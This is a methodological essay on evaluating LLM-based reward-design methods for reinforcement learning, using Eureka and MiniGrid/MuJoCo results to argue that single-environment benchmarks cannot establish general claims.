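# Evaluating automated reward-design methods on standard benchmarks, and why results from a single environment do not establish generality

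## What a reward-design method does and what its evaluation measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which maps observations to actions, to maximize the total reward. The reward function therefore determines what the agent learns to do, and a small mistake in it can produce a policy that earns high reward without completing the task.

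A human programmer usually writes the reward function, as Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem*. The work is slow. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their resulting rewards were suboptimal. Automated reward-design methods take in a task and return a reward function. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, did this by combining and mutating small programs. In many newer methods, a large language model writes the function as code. Evaluating such a method means finding out whether it would return a good reward for a new task, but all the measurements come from tasks on which someone has already tried it.

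### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey-8×8 is a small grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal square on the other side. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward and picking something up. The environment's own reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only at the goal. An agent that starts by moving at random may never reach the goal, and then it has no reward to learn from.

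Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on this task for 3,000 attempts each with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. With only the sparse reward, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of their last hundred attempts, averaged over ten training runs. With a shaped reward, which adds bonuses for progress along the way (say, 0.2 for picking up the key), they succeeded every time. A person wrote that shaped reward and tuned the size of its bonuses.

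Shaping can also produce the wrong behavior. One function that a language model wrote for the same task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Ten steps in any direction therefore earned as much as a 0.2 bonus for the key, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It accumulated a high reward, but its success rate was about 5%.

One form of shaping prevents this. It assigns each state *s* a score Φ(*s*) and gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the learner's discount factor for later reward. The bonuses cancel around a closed loop (completely so when γ is 1), so the agent gains nothing by circling. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Language models that are not restricted to this form can generate any plausible-looking bonus, and Wang and colleagues accordingly claim no such guarantee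 for the rewards in their experiments. Checking the effect of such rewards therefore requires training an agent with them.

### The reward design problem

Evaluating a designed reward requires a measure of success separate from that reward. In DoorKey, this measure is the success rate. Researchers generally call it a fitness function, *F*, which is the benchmark's own measure of how well a trained policy does the task.

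The idea of searching for a reward that serves a separate fitness function goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* One of their experiments shows why the reward and the fitness function should differ. An agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they searched, the best one penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst to some degree, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent kept drinking and neglected to eat.

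A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the general problem as an equation. For an agent *A*, the optimal reward function is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

The chosen reward *r* is the one with the highest average score *F*(*h*), where *h* is the history an agent produces by acting in an environment *E* drawn from a distribution *P* and learning from *r*.

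Ma and colleagues take their definition of the reward design problem from a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto and adapt it to code. The problem has four parts: a world model *M* (the states, the actions and the rule by which actions change states), a space of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ that turns a reward function into a policy, and the fitness function *F*. The designer can query *F* only by submitting policies for scoring. The task is to write the reward function *R* that maximizes $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) states the problem in the same form.

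Both definitions include the learning algorithm, so a reward is good only for a particular learner, and the best reward may change if the algorithm or its settings change. The older equation averages over environments, but the newer one contains a single environment, *M*, so a solution to Eureka's problem is a solution for only that environment.

### Policy, reward function, design method

Three different things can produce a good score, and they are easy to confuse because papers use the same kind of number, the fitness of a trained policy, as evidence for all three.

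A high score *F*(π) shows that the trained policy π performs one particular task in one simulator. The best-known result in the Eureka paper, a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen, is of this kind. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the spinning sequence, using the same reward in both stages. Without the first stage, the policy could not complete a single cycle. The result shows what a machine-written reward and a well-chosen curriculum can achieve together, but not how often the method returns a reward that good.

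The score of a reward function *R* is the average of $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, the fitness of the policy trained with *R*, over several training runs. Each run uses a different RL seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, so runs with the same reward can turn out differently. A high average means that this learner reliably learns the task from that reward.

The design method, call it *D*, takes a task and returns a reward, and may return a different one each time, since the language model samples its output. Scoring *D* therefore means averaging over seeds, over design runs (complete executions of the method, each ending in one chosen reward function) and over environments:

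$$\text{score}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D(M)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}} \, [F_M(\mathcal{A}_M(R))]$$

$F_M$ is the fitness function of environment *M*, rescaled where necessary so that scores from different tasks can be averaged. Only a good average score across tasks supports the claim that the method works in general.

A single reward function can score much higher than the average for the method that produced it. On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues also tested a simple method, a single request to a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) for a reward function, with a new function for each of ten runs. The average success rate was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. Ten numbers between 0 and 100 with that average cannot have a standard deviation much above 50, so some rewards must have solved the task almost every time while others hardly helped. Publishing only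 the best of the ten would have shown a nearly perfect reward function without revealing that the method often fails. Cardenoso and Caarls found the same pattern in control tasks, where the average candidate failed and only repeated runs produced good ones.

A method's effect can also vary between environments. The same one-request method that raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 2.3% to 58.3% lowered it on LavaGap, a grid world with lava to avoid, from 64.4% with no shaping to 38.2%.

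### How Eureka works

Eureka is the method against which most later ones compare themselves, and its procedure is simple enough to follow step by step.

The method begins with a prompt that contains a description of the task, one sentence or one paragraph long, and the environment's source code with any reward code removed. A script automatically trims the source code to the parts that expose the state and action variables. The instructions are generic: write a reward function, use only variables that exist in the environment, and return the separate components of the reward along with the total. The prompt includes no example rewards or task-specific hints.

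Eureka's backbone model, the language model that a design method calls, was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It returns 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. Eureka then trains a policy on each working candidate and scores the policy with the fitness function.

The next step is feedback, which the paper calls reward reflection. A program writes out, as text, the values of each reward component and of the fitness function at intervals during the best candidate's training. This text is followed by fixed advice for the language model. If success stayed near zero throughout, the advice is to rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changed, the advice is to rescale, rewrite or drop it, because the learner could not optimise it. If a component is much larger than the others, the advice is to shrink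 it. The language model receives the values, the advice and the best candidate's code, then writes 16 new versions.

The edits can be specific. In one example, for a hand that has to turn an object, the revision sharpened the rotation term by raising a constant from 20 to 30, replaced the raw distance between fingertips and object with a bounded exponential, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

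Eureka repeats this cycle five times, generating up to 80 candidate reward functions, and keeps the best one. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per environment, as random restarts meant to find better maxima, which brings the total to as many as 400 candidates per task. A method's candidate budget is the number of reward functions it may generate and test by training in one design run. Eureka's budget is large, and fast simulation on graphics cards made it feasible.

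Both halves of the loop seem to contribute. When Ma and colleagues used the budget of two iterations for 32 first attempts, with no revision, the results were worse than after two ordinary iterations. When they reduced the feedback to the fitness values alone, the average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. The same fitness function picks the winner of every batch during the search and supplies the score in the results.

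### The result of 2023

The paper's main claim covers 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come with the IsaacGym simulator and twenty come from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. Ma and colleagues compared the method's reward functions with those the benchmarks' creators had written for the same tasks. For each final reward function, they trained five new policies, took the highest fitness among ten checkpoints from each training run, and averaged the five values.

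The nine IsaacGym tasks have fitness functions in different units. For balancing a pole it is how long the pole stays up, for the four-legged Ant how far it has moved forward since the last step, and for the quadcopter the distance from its target with a minus sign. To put these on one scale, the paper uses the human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

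"Sparse" is the fitness reached by training on the fitness function *F* itself, and "Human" is the fitness reached by training on the reward written by the benchmark's designers. If the sparse reward gets 2, the human reward 6 and the new method 8, the new method scores (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5. The human reward scores 1 by construction. On the two-handed tasks, where *F* only records success or failure, the paper reports plain success rates.

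By these measures, Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. (The 83% matches 24 of 29 tasks, a count that, going by the body of the paper, includes ties.) This is impressive as a historical result, because a language model from early 2023, without any tuning to the task, wrote rewards that were competitive with those of the researchers who had built the benchmarks. However, the result is specific to that model, that simulator and a very large candidate budget, so it does not measure what current methods can do.

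### Other families of methods

L2R (Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses templates. One language-model call fills in a form that describes the desired motion, and another turns the form into calls to reward terms that a human has already programmed. Ma and colleagues built a version of L2R as a baseline. For a running humanoid, it produced three lines, which set a torso height of 1.1, a torso velocity of 3.6 and an angle to the target of zero. It had a human-normalised score of 0.0. Whether such rebuilt baselines are fair is a separate question, since a template method depends on who writes the templates.

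Text2Reward has the language model write free-form code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and can refine it with comments from a person who watches the trained agent. CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, replaces the person with an automatic evaluator. The evaluator includes a check that needs no new training. It keeps successful and failed attempts from earlier training runs and computes the reward that a new reward function would have given each one. A sound reward function should give successes more reward per step than failures. If it ranks too many pairs of successes and failures in the wrong order, CARD skips the training and sends the language model an explanation instead. Sun and colleagues report that CARD uses one query per iteration for two iterations,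 while Eureka uses 16 queries per iteration for five.

Other methods change how candidates are searched or how they are scored. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for deciding which branch to explore next, to make more use of earlier feedback. LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, has language models derive the performance measures from a written description of the system and its goal, so it doesn't need a supplied fitness function. New methods continue to appear. *ROOT* (2026) is one, and it cites REvolve, R\*, ORSO, CARD and RF-Agent.

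Older methods learn the reward from data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of the task done well, while preference-based reinforcement learning fits one to judgements about which of two attempts was better. Both need data that is expensive to collect from people. Newer versions such as RL-VLM-F get the judgements from a model that handles images and text. The learned reward is typically a trained network, which people can't read line by line as they can reward code. This makes little difference to evaluation, because researchers can train a new agent on either kind of reward.

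### The benchmarks

A handful of benchmarks recur in this literature.

- IsaacGym is NVIDIA's simulator for training robot controllers on graphics cards; its tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand.
- IsaacLab is NVIDIA's successor to IsaacGym.
- Bi-DexHands has a pair of simulated human-like hands throw, catch, stack, pour and open things, and provides the twenty two-handed tasks in the Eureka paper.
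- MiniGrid is the family of small grid worlds to which DoorKey and LavaGap belong.
- MuJoCo is a physics engine, and its name also stands for the classic control tasks that run on it, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-dimensional runner HalfCheetah.
- ManiSkill is a collection of object-manipulation tasks for simulated robots (its second version, ManiSkill2, is the one in the CARD experiments).
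- Meta-World is a collection of short tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button.

Each benchmark environment comes with a description, a fitness function, and usually a hand-written reward, and the three need not agree. The official text for the Bi-DexHands task DoorCloseInward, which Ma and colleagues list verbatim as the task description, calls for opening a closed door, the opposite of what the task's name implies. The fitness function returns 1 when a quantity named `door_handle_dist` is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a score on the task measures how often that quantity falls below 0.5.

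## Stating the claim, and what one environment can support

A score on one benchmark task can be evidence for several claims, some much broader than others. Each claim is a prediction about what would happen if someone repeated some part of the work, so it can be tested by repeating that part.

### From narrow claims to broad ones

The table sorts the usual claims roughly by breadth and gives the repetition that each one needs.

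| Claim | What to repeat | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| This reward function trains a good policy again | Policy training, with new RL seeds | Reward function, task, learner |
| The method finds a good reward for this task again | The whole design run, with fresh output from the backbone model | Task, learner, backbone model |
| The method copes with variants of the task | Design runs on larger grids, altered robot bodies, other stopping rules | The goal of the task |
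| The method works on other tasks in this simulator | Design runs on many of its tasks | Simulator and the variables it exposes |
| The method works in other domains | Design runs in several unrelated simulators | Learner, backbone model |
| The method works with other learners or language models | Design runs with other learning algorithms and backbone models | The set of tasks |

Repeating part of an experiment tests one claim but not the broader ones. Training fifty policies on a single reward function gives a precise estimate of how well that reward function performs, but the method may have found it by chance. Running the method fifty times on DoorKey shows how well it designs rewards for DoorKey, but not for other environments.

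In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat. Individual rats differ, so a researcher runs many of them through a maze before describing the subspecies. The maze can likewise stand for the environment. Running more rats gives a more exact account of how the subspecies handles that maze, but a claim about mazes in general requires testing in more mazes.

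The table lists learners and language models last, but they are a separate dimension from tasks. Testing thirty tasks with one learner is no substitute for testing one task with thirty learners, or vice versa. Wang and colleagues trained every policy with PPO and limit their conclusions to PPO. They also tried four language models from three providers, with three seeds each on four environments, and call the sample too small for strong claims about models. Each of their ten runs per environment has its own reward function, so the averages reflect both how consistently the method finds a good reward and the luck of policy training.

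A testable claim specifies the method, its learner and backbone model, the method it beats, the fitness function, the tasks covered and the size of the advantage. "Our method designs better rewards" leaves out nearly all of that. Wang and colleagues claim only that their method improves on one-shot rewards (from a single request to the language model) in sparse, structured tasks under PPO, where those rewards fail for reasons a program can diagnose.

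### The variance of a difference

Some arithmetic shows how much precision an author loses by making a broad claim from a narrow repetition. Take two design methods, A and B, pair up their runs, and let *d* be A's fitness minus B's in percentage points of success. For environment *e*, design run *r* and RL seed *s*,

$$d_{ers} = \delta + a_e + b_{er} + c_{ers}$$

Here δ is the general effect, A's average advantage over all the environments the claim covers. The term $a_e$ is the method-by-environment interaction, which is how far A's advantage in environment *e* departs from δ. The term $b_{er}$ comes from the reward functions that the two methods happened to produce in that design run, and $c_{ers}$ comes from the random seed. All three terms have mean zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{env}}$, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

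Averaging *n* independent draws divides their variance by *n*. An experiment with *E* environments, *R* design runs in each and *S* seeds per design run draws *a* only *E* times, *b* *E*×*R* times and *c* *E*×*R*×*S* times. The variance of the average difference is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{env}}^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{E R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{E R S}$$

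The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true δ. The first term is not divided by *R* or *S*, so only more environments can reduce it.

With invented standard deviations of 20 points for the interaction, 15 for design runs and 5 for seeds, one environment with ten design runs of five seeds each gives a variance of 400 + 22.5 + 0.5 = 423, and a standard error of 20.6 points. The standard error calculated from that experiment's data would be about 4.8, the square root of 22.5 + 0.5, because data from one environment can't show the variation between environments. Ten environments with one design run of five seeds each give a variance of 40 + 22.5 + 0.5 = 63, and a standard error of 7.9. Both plans use ten design runs and fifty final trainings, so they need the same compute if the environments are about equally demanding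 to run.

| Plan (environments × design runs × seeds) | Total design runs | Standard error for the general effect | Standard error for these environments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 × 5 | 10 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 × 1,000 × 5 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 × 1 × 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 × 10 × 5 | 100 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Doing a hundred times as much work in the single environment reduces the standard error for the general effect only from 20.6 to 20.0. The reported standard error falls from 4.8 to 0.5, so the author becomes far more confident while learning almost nothing more about the general effect.

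The 4.8 is a valid standard error for A's advantage in this one environment, which is $\delta + a_1$, not for $\delta$ alone. With data from only one environment, the author cannot separate $\delta$ from $a_1$, however many design runs there are, and cannot estimate $\sigma_{\text{env}}$ either.

Suppose the measured difference is 15 points. The author's 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24, so A looks clearly better, but the interval for the general effect runs from −25 to +55.

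Or suppose that A and B are equally good on average, so that δ is zero. The author reports a difference whenever the measured difference exceeds 1.96 × 4.8, or 9.4 points, and expects to be wrong 5% of the time. If all the terms are normally distributed, the measured difference exceeds 9.4 points about 65% of the time, favoring A and B equally often. Two groups working in different environments could easily publish opposite findings, and each finding would replicate in its own environment.

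A method can be better on average and still do worse in many environments. If A is 10 points better on average and the interaction (the standard deviation of A's advantage across environments) is 20 points, B is better in about 31% of environments. Even with ten environments, the estimate of the average advantage is imprecise. Because the spread is also estimated from only those ten, a standard error of 7.9 points corresponds to a 95% interval of about 18 points either way.

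### The same mistake with words

Psychologists have argued for half a century about the same problem with words instead of environments. Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment he took from Coleman. Two experimenters want to know whether people score higher with nouns or with verbs in some language task. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random, keeps those lists fixed and recruits participants. One finds a significant difference in favor of nouns, and the other finds one in favor of verbs.

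Both experimenters allowed for variation among people but not among words. In statistical terms, they treated the words as a fixed effect, assuming that the particular choice of words made no difference to the claim. Treating words as a random effect allows for the possibility that other words would have given a different answer. In an evaluation of reward design, the environments correspond to the words, and the seeds and design runs correspond to the participants.

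Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests allowing for only one source of variation, people or items, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. (The 65% in the example above is thirteen times the intended 5%.) They also found that tests allowing for both sources become very conservative when items vary little, so an author who treats environments as random may miss a real effect if the interaction is small.

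Yarkoni's article *The generalizability crisis* extends the complaint to most of psychology. Researchers routinely treat participants as a random factor, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalize over them. Machine learning papers have started to separate these sources of variation. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), on multilingual leaderboards, distinguishes the variation between repeated tests in one language from the variation between languages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions in a test as random effects. When it compared six language models on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, this analysis changed which claims about the ranking a reader should believe.

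### Thirteen environments

The 20 points in the worked example were invented, and the argument depends on the interaction being large. We can check whether it is with the study by Wang and colleagues, which applies the same procedure to thirteen environments, nine from MiniGrid and four from MuJoCo.

Wang and colleagues tested refined rewards as well as no shaping and one-shot rewards. To refine a reward, they first trained an agent on it briefly, for 500 attempts on the grid tasks and 200 on the MuJoCo tasks. A program then checked for known symptoms, such as high reward with low success, and the language model revised the code in response, up to three times. They then trained a new agent from scratch on the final version.

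Each cell averages the last hundred attempts of ten training runs, or six runs for the refined rewards on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Those two tasks have no success criterion, so their numbers are returns (total reward per attempt).

| Environment | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
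| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
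| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

(The one-shot figure for LavaGap, 64.3%, replaces the 38.2% given earlier. One-shot rewards made no difference there.)

Imagine that three groups had each run one of these environments and written a paper about it.

The group using DoorKey-8×8 finds that a one-shot reward raises the success rate by 56 percentage points, about 3.7 standard errors, and that refinement brings the rate close to 100%. The group concludes that language models write effective rewards and that feedback makes them reliable.

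The group with FourRooms, where the agent must find a goal in four connected rooms, finds that a one-shot reward lowers success by 7.3 points, about three standard errors. Refinement recovers roughly half of the loss. The hand-written reward does worst, so this group concludes that shaping hurts performance and that the sparse reward is best left alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because bonuses for intermediate steps interfere with exploration in open layouts.

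The group using Hopper gets returns of 453, 485 and 472, which are too close to tell apart. If it also trains on the default reward for 1,600 attempts instead of 1,000, matching the total that refinement uses, the return rises to 882. In its paper, the group recommends training for longer and not worrying about the reward.

Each of these groups worked carefully and repeated its runs. The differences on DoorKey and FourRooms point in opposite directions, and both would pass a conventional significance test. Running more seeds would only make each group more confident in its own conclusion.

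The reversal can occur even within the same kind of task. DoorKey-5×5 is the same puzzle in a smaller grid, where the agent already succeeds 99.8% of the time without shaping. With one-shot rewards, success averaged 85.3% because some of the rewards hurt performance. With only ten runs, though, a drop of this size could be due to chance.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the interaction. On the nine grid tasks, the refined result minus the one-shot result ranges from −0.8 points on ObstructedMaze to +55.5 on KeyCorridor, with an average of 16.1 and a standard deviation of 20.0. Judging by the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report, about a fifth of the variance is noise from having only ten runs per cell. That leaves a standard deviation of roughly 18 points for the interaction itself, which is close to the invented figure, at least for these tasks and this pair of methods.

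The data support the claim that, with PPO and Claude Haiku 4.5, refinement raised success over one-shot rewards by an average of 16 percentage points across nine MiniGrid tasks, with a standard error of about 7 points and hardly any gain on four of the tasks. This claim is less striking than "from 2.3% to 97.6%", but it is a much better guide to results on a tenth grid task.

Each significance test in the paper compares two conditions in a single environment, and none tests the average over environments. Wang and colleagues list twelve primary comparisons, nine of them significant after a correction for multiple testing. The seven grid comparisons come from only three environments, DoorKey-8×8, KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup, because the authors concentrated on tasks where they expected the method to help most. FourRooms is not included. The tests suit the paper's narrow claim, but "nine out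 of twelve" is not a success rate over tasks in general.

### Two versions of Hopper

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether a well-chosen environment can represent others of its kind, so that a result on Hopper would at least hold for simulated one-legged robots. Two widely used benchmark suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, each include a Hopper. Both versions run on MuJoCo and require the robot to hop forward without falling over.

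The versions differ in three main ways. The DeepMind robot has an extra link in its torso, and so an extra joint to control. Its reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, while the Gym reward adds a bonus for staying upright to a bonus for forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. A Gym attempt ends when the robot falls over, but a DeepMind attempt continues to step 1,000, with zero reward for each step the robot stays down.

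Voelcker and colleagues ran three reward-based learning algorithms on both the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds and the same settings. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the environment behaves. On the Gym Hopper, SAC solved the task and the two model-based algorithms did as well or better. The ranking changed on the DeepMind Hopper, where SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward.

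The rule that stops an episode early after a fall does not explain most of the gap. Voelcker and colleagues ran a third version, the Gym Hopper with that rule removed, and SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, though MBPO got worse. The result also does not show that model-based learning as a whole fails on the DeepMind Hopper, since another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, performs well there.

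They also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of distinguishable skills without any reward. Its original paper showed a Gym Hopper moving in various ways. On the DeepMind version, it learned to lie still in different poses. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without the stopping rule nothing discourages the robot from falling into one. A reader of the original paper would have credited the algorithm with behavior that depended partly on a rule in the environment.

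Some of the drop may reflect years of tuning to the Gym version, since all four algorithms were first published with results on it. Voelcker and colleagues moderately retuned MBPO and ALM but could not get good performance on the DeepMind version, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The distinction matters little to an evaluator, because tuning to the test environment is another reason a score there may not carry over.

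The study compares learning algorithms under each environment's own reward, so it bears on reward design only indirectly. But reward-design runs evaluate each candidate reward by training a learner on it, so a change of environment that reverses the order of learners could well change which candidates score best. The table above uses the Gym version of Hopper, and the near-tie between conditions there may not hold on the other version.

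### A sample from which population?

The variance formula assumes that the environments are drawn at random from the population the claim covers, but no one chooses benchmarks that way. Voelcker and colleagues complain that authors seldom justify their choice of environments and tend to rely on intuitive labels such as "legged robots", and their own results show that such a label guarantees little. A critic can reasonably ask what population an average over nine grid worlds is supposed to describe, and whether its standard error means anything.

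An author who drops the interaction term and attaches the 4.8 to a general claim still assumes that A's advantage is the same in every environment. That assumption is far stronger than random sampling, and the thirteen-environment table contradicts it.

The claim can be stated honestly in two ways. One is to treat the environments as fixed and claim only an average over the named tasks. The interaction term can then be left out of the standard error, which is 4.8 in the worked example for ten environments with one design run each. The other is to keep the general claim but read it as a prediction about further tasks built and selected in the same way. An average over MiniGrid tasks is then some evidence about performance on the next MiniGrid task, but very little evidence about performance on a warehouse robot.

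Real benchmarks are not random samples of environments, and this mostly makes their evidence weaker than the formula implies. Some tasks are related. DoorKey-5×5 and DoorKey-8×8, for example, share a puzzle, so together they carry less information than two independent draws. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* handles the same problem among test questions by adding a random effect for each cluster of related questions. Selection is a more serious problem. If authors choose environments because their method does well there, every draw is biased in the same direction, and adding more such environments only reduces the standard error around the wrong number.

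However, a benchmark designed for variety may contain more extreme tasks than the population does, and the spread between its environments would then overstate the interaction. That could justify a somewhat smaller standard error than the formula gives, but hardly one a quarter of the size.

Patterson and colleagues are even more skeptical. They think it is difficult to show that an algorithm is generally better from its performance across several environments alone, and they prefer experiments that explain why it works. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to understand an algorithm. But a practitioner choosing between two reward-design methods for a new task also needs an estimate of which is more likely to succeed, and can't get one from an explanation without a measured average.

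### What one environment does establish

Some claims need only a single case, most plainly the claim that something is possible. Eureka's pen-spinning hand is an example, and no second task was needed to show that it could be done. Patterson and colleagues say the same of challenge problems, which are tasks nobody yet knows how to solve well. Good performance on one can be worth publishing with only basic baselines, or with none.

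A single environment can also refute a universal claim. The standard example in reinforcement learning is Baird's counterexample, a problem with only seven states. Temporal-difference learning, which updates its predictions of future reward using its own later predictions, can diverge there when it learns about one policy from data that another policy generated, so the method is not safe in general. The FourRooms result likewise refutes the claim that shaping from a language model never does harm. This refutation concerns only FourRooms, so the narrow standard error is the right one, and the group in the imaginary example would have been justified if it had concluded no more than this.

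Patterson and colleagues also recommend single environments, which they call diagnostic environments, for studying how a mechanism works. A good one isolates the issue that the algorithm is meant to solve, so that the experimenter can predict the outcome with confidence. A test of memory, for instance, might use a small grid world in which the agent has to remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. Because the setting is simple, the cause of an unexpected result is easy to find. Researchers have kept learning from Baird's seven-state example in this way. Some adaptive step-size rules and periodically frozen prediction targets appear to prevent the divergence, though no theory implies that they should. Emphatic TD should converge there in theory, but it varies so much in practice that it converges very poorly without careful tuning.

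In reward design, the DoorKey agent that walked in circles, collecting 0.02 per step, is a diagnostic result of this kind. It shows how a repeated bonus can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The explanation does not depend on keys or doors, so there is reason to expect the same problem wherever an agent is rewarded for each step of a motion it can repeat indefinitely. An author can generalize from one environment when the argument rests on a mechanism like this, provided that its conditions also hold in the new environment.

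One environment can also expose a fault in the design method itself. The program that Wang and colleagues used to diagnose bad rewards raised an alarm when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Hopper has no success criterion, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while rewards were in the hundreds. The alarm therefore went off in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from its reward function. The cause implies that the same alarm would misfire on any task with large rewards and no success signal, as it did on HalfCheetah. Wang and colleagues replaced the check on locomotion tasks with one based on the trend in returns, and the false alarms stopped. However, Hopper's average return was 525 with the faulty check and 472 with the new one, a difference well within the noise, so the fault was not what was limiting performance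 on Hopper.

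## Choosing the environments

An author who wants to claim that a method designs good rewards "for robot manipulation" first has to define which tasks that phrase covers. Otherwise, nobody can judge whether the chosen tasks are representative. One possible definition is "tasks for one or two simulated arms or hands, in which a program can check success and the source code names the state variables". This excludes walking robots, camera input and real hardware, so the claim does not cover them either.

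### Properties that should matter to reward design

Within the boundary, environments should differ in properties that could plausibly make reward design easier or harder. The table lists six, mostly with examples from benchmarks already described. The package task comes from HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested their method, RDA, on HumanoidBench in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*.

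| Property | Easier end | Harder end |
|---|---|---|
| Native reward | Ant: progress at every step | BlockStack: 1 once the blocks form a tower, otherwise 0 |
| Exploration | DoorKey-5×5: 99.8% success with the sparse reward alone | DoorKey-8×8: 2.3% |
| Subgoals | Cartpole: keep the pole upright | Package: walk to it, get behind it, touch it, push it |
| Horizon | Lifting an object from a table | Walking to an object before pushing it |
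| Numbers in the observation and the action | Cartpole: 4 and 1 | TwoCatchUnderarm: 446 and 52 |
| State variables | IsaacGym Humanoid: named quantities | MuJoCo Humanoid: positions in one array of 376 numbers |

Readable state variables can reveal much of the reward function that a method is supposed to design. The observation code for the IsaacGym Humanoid computes a quantity called `potentials`, which is minus the distance to a target divided by the time step, and keeps its previous value. A language model that reads this code only has to subtract the old value from the new one to get the robot's speed toward the target, which is close to what the fitness function measures.

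The MuJoCo Humanoid puts all its observations into one long array, with a comment that explains the entries. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on this version, changing only a formatting tip in the prompt. Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward. Eureka evidently coped with less convenient code, though this was a single task and the comment made the array much easier to interpret.

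The author can then draw a grid with a row for each candidate environment and a column for each property, and look for missing combinations. Six properties with two values each give 64 combinations, which is too many to run in practice. In principle, eight environments can cover all four combinations of every pair of properties, an arrangement statisticians call a fractional factorial design. Existing benchmarks won't match this design exactly, but the aim is to keep the properties from varying together.

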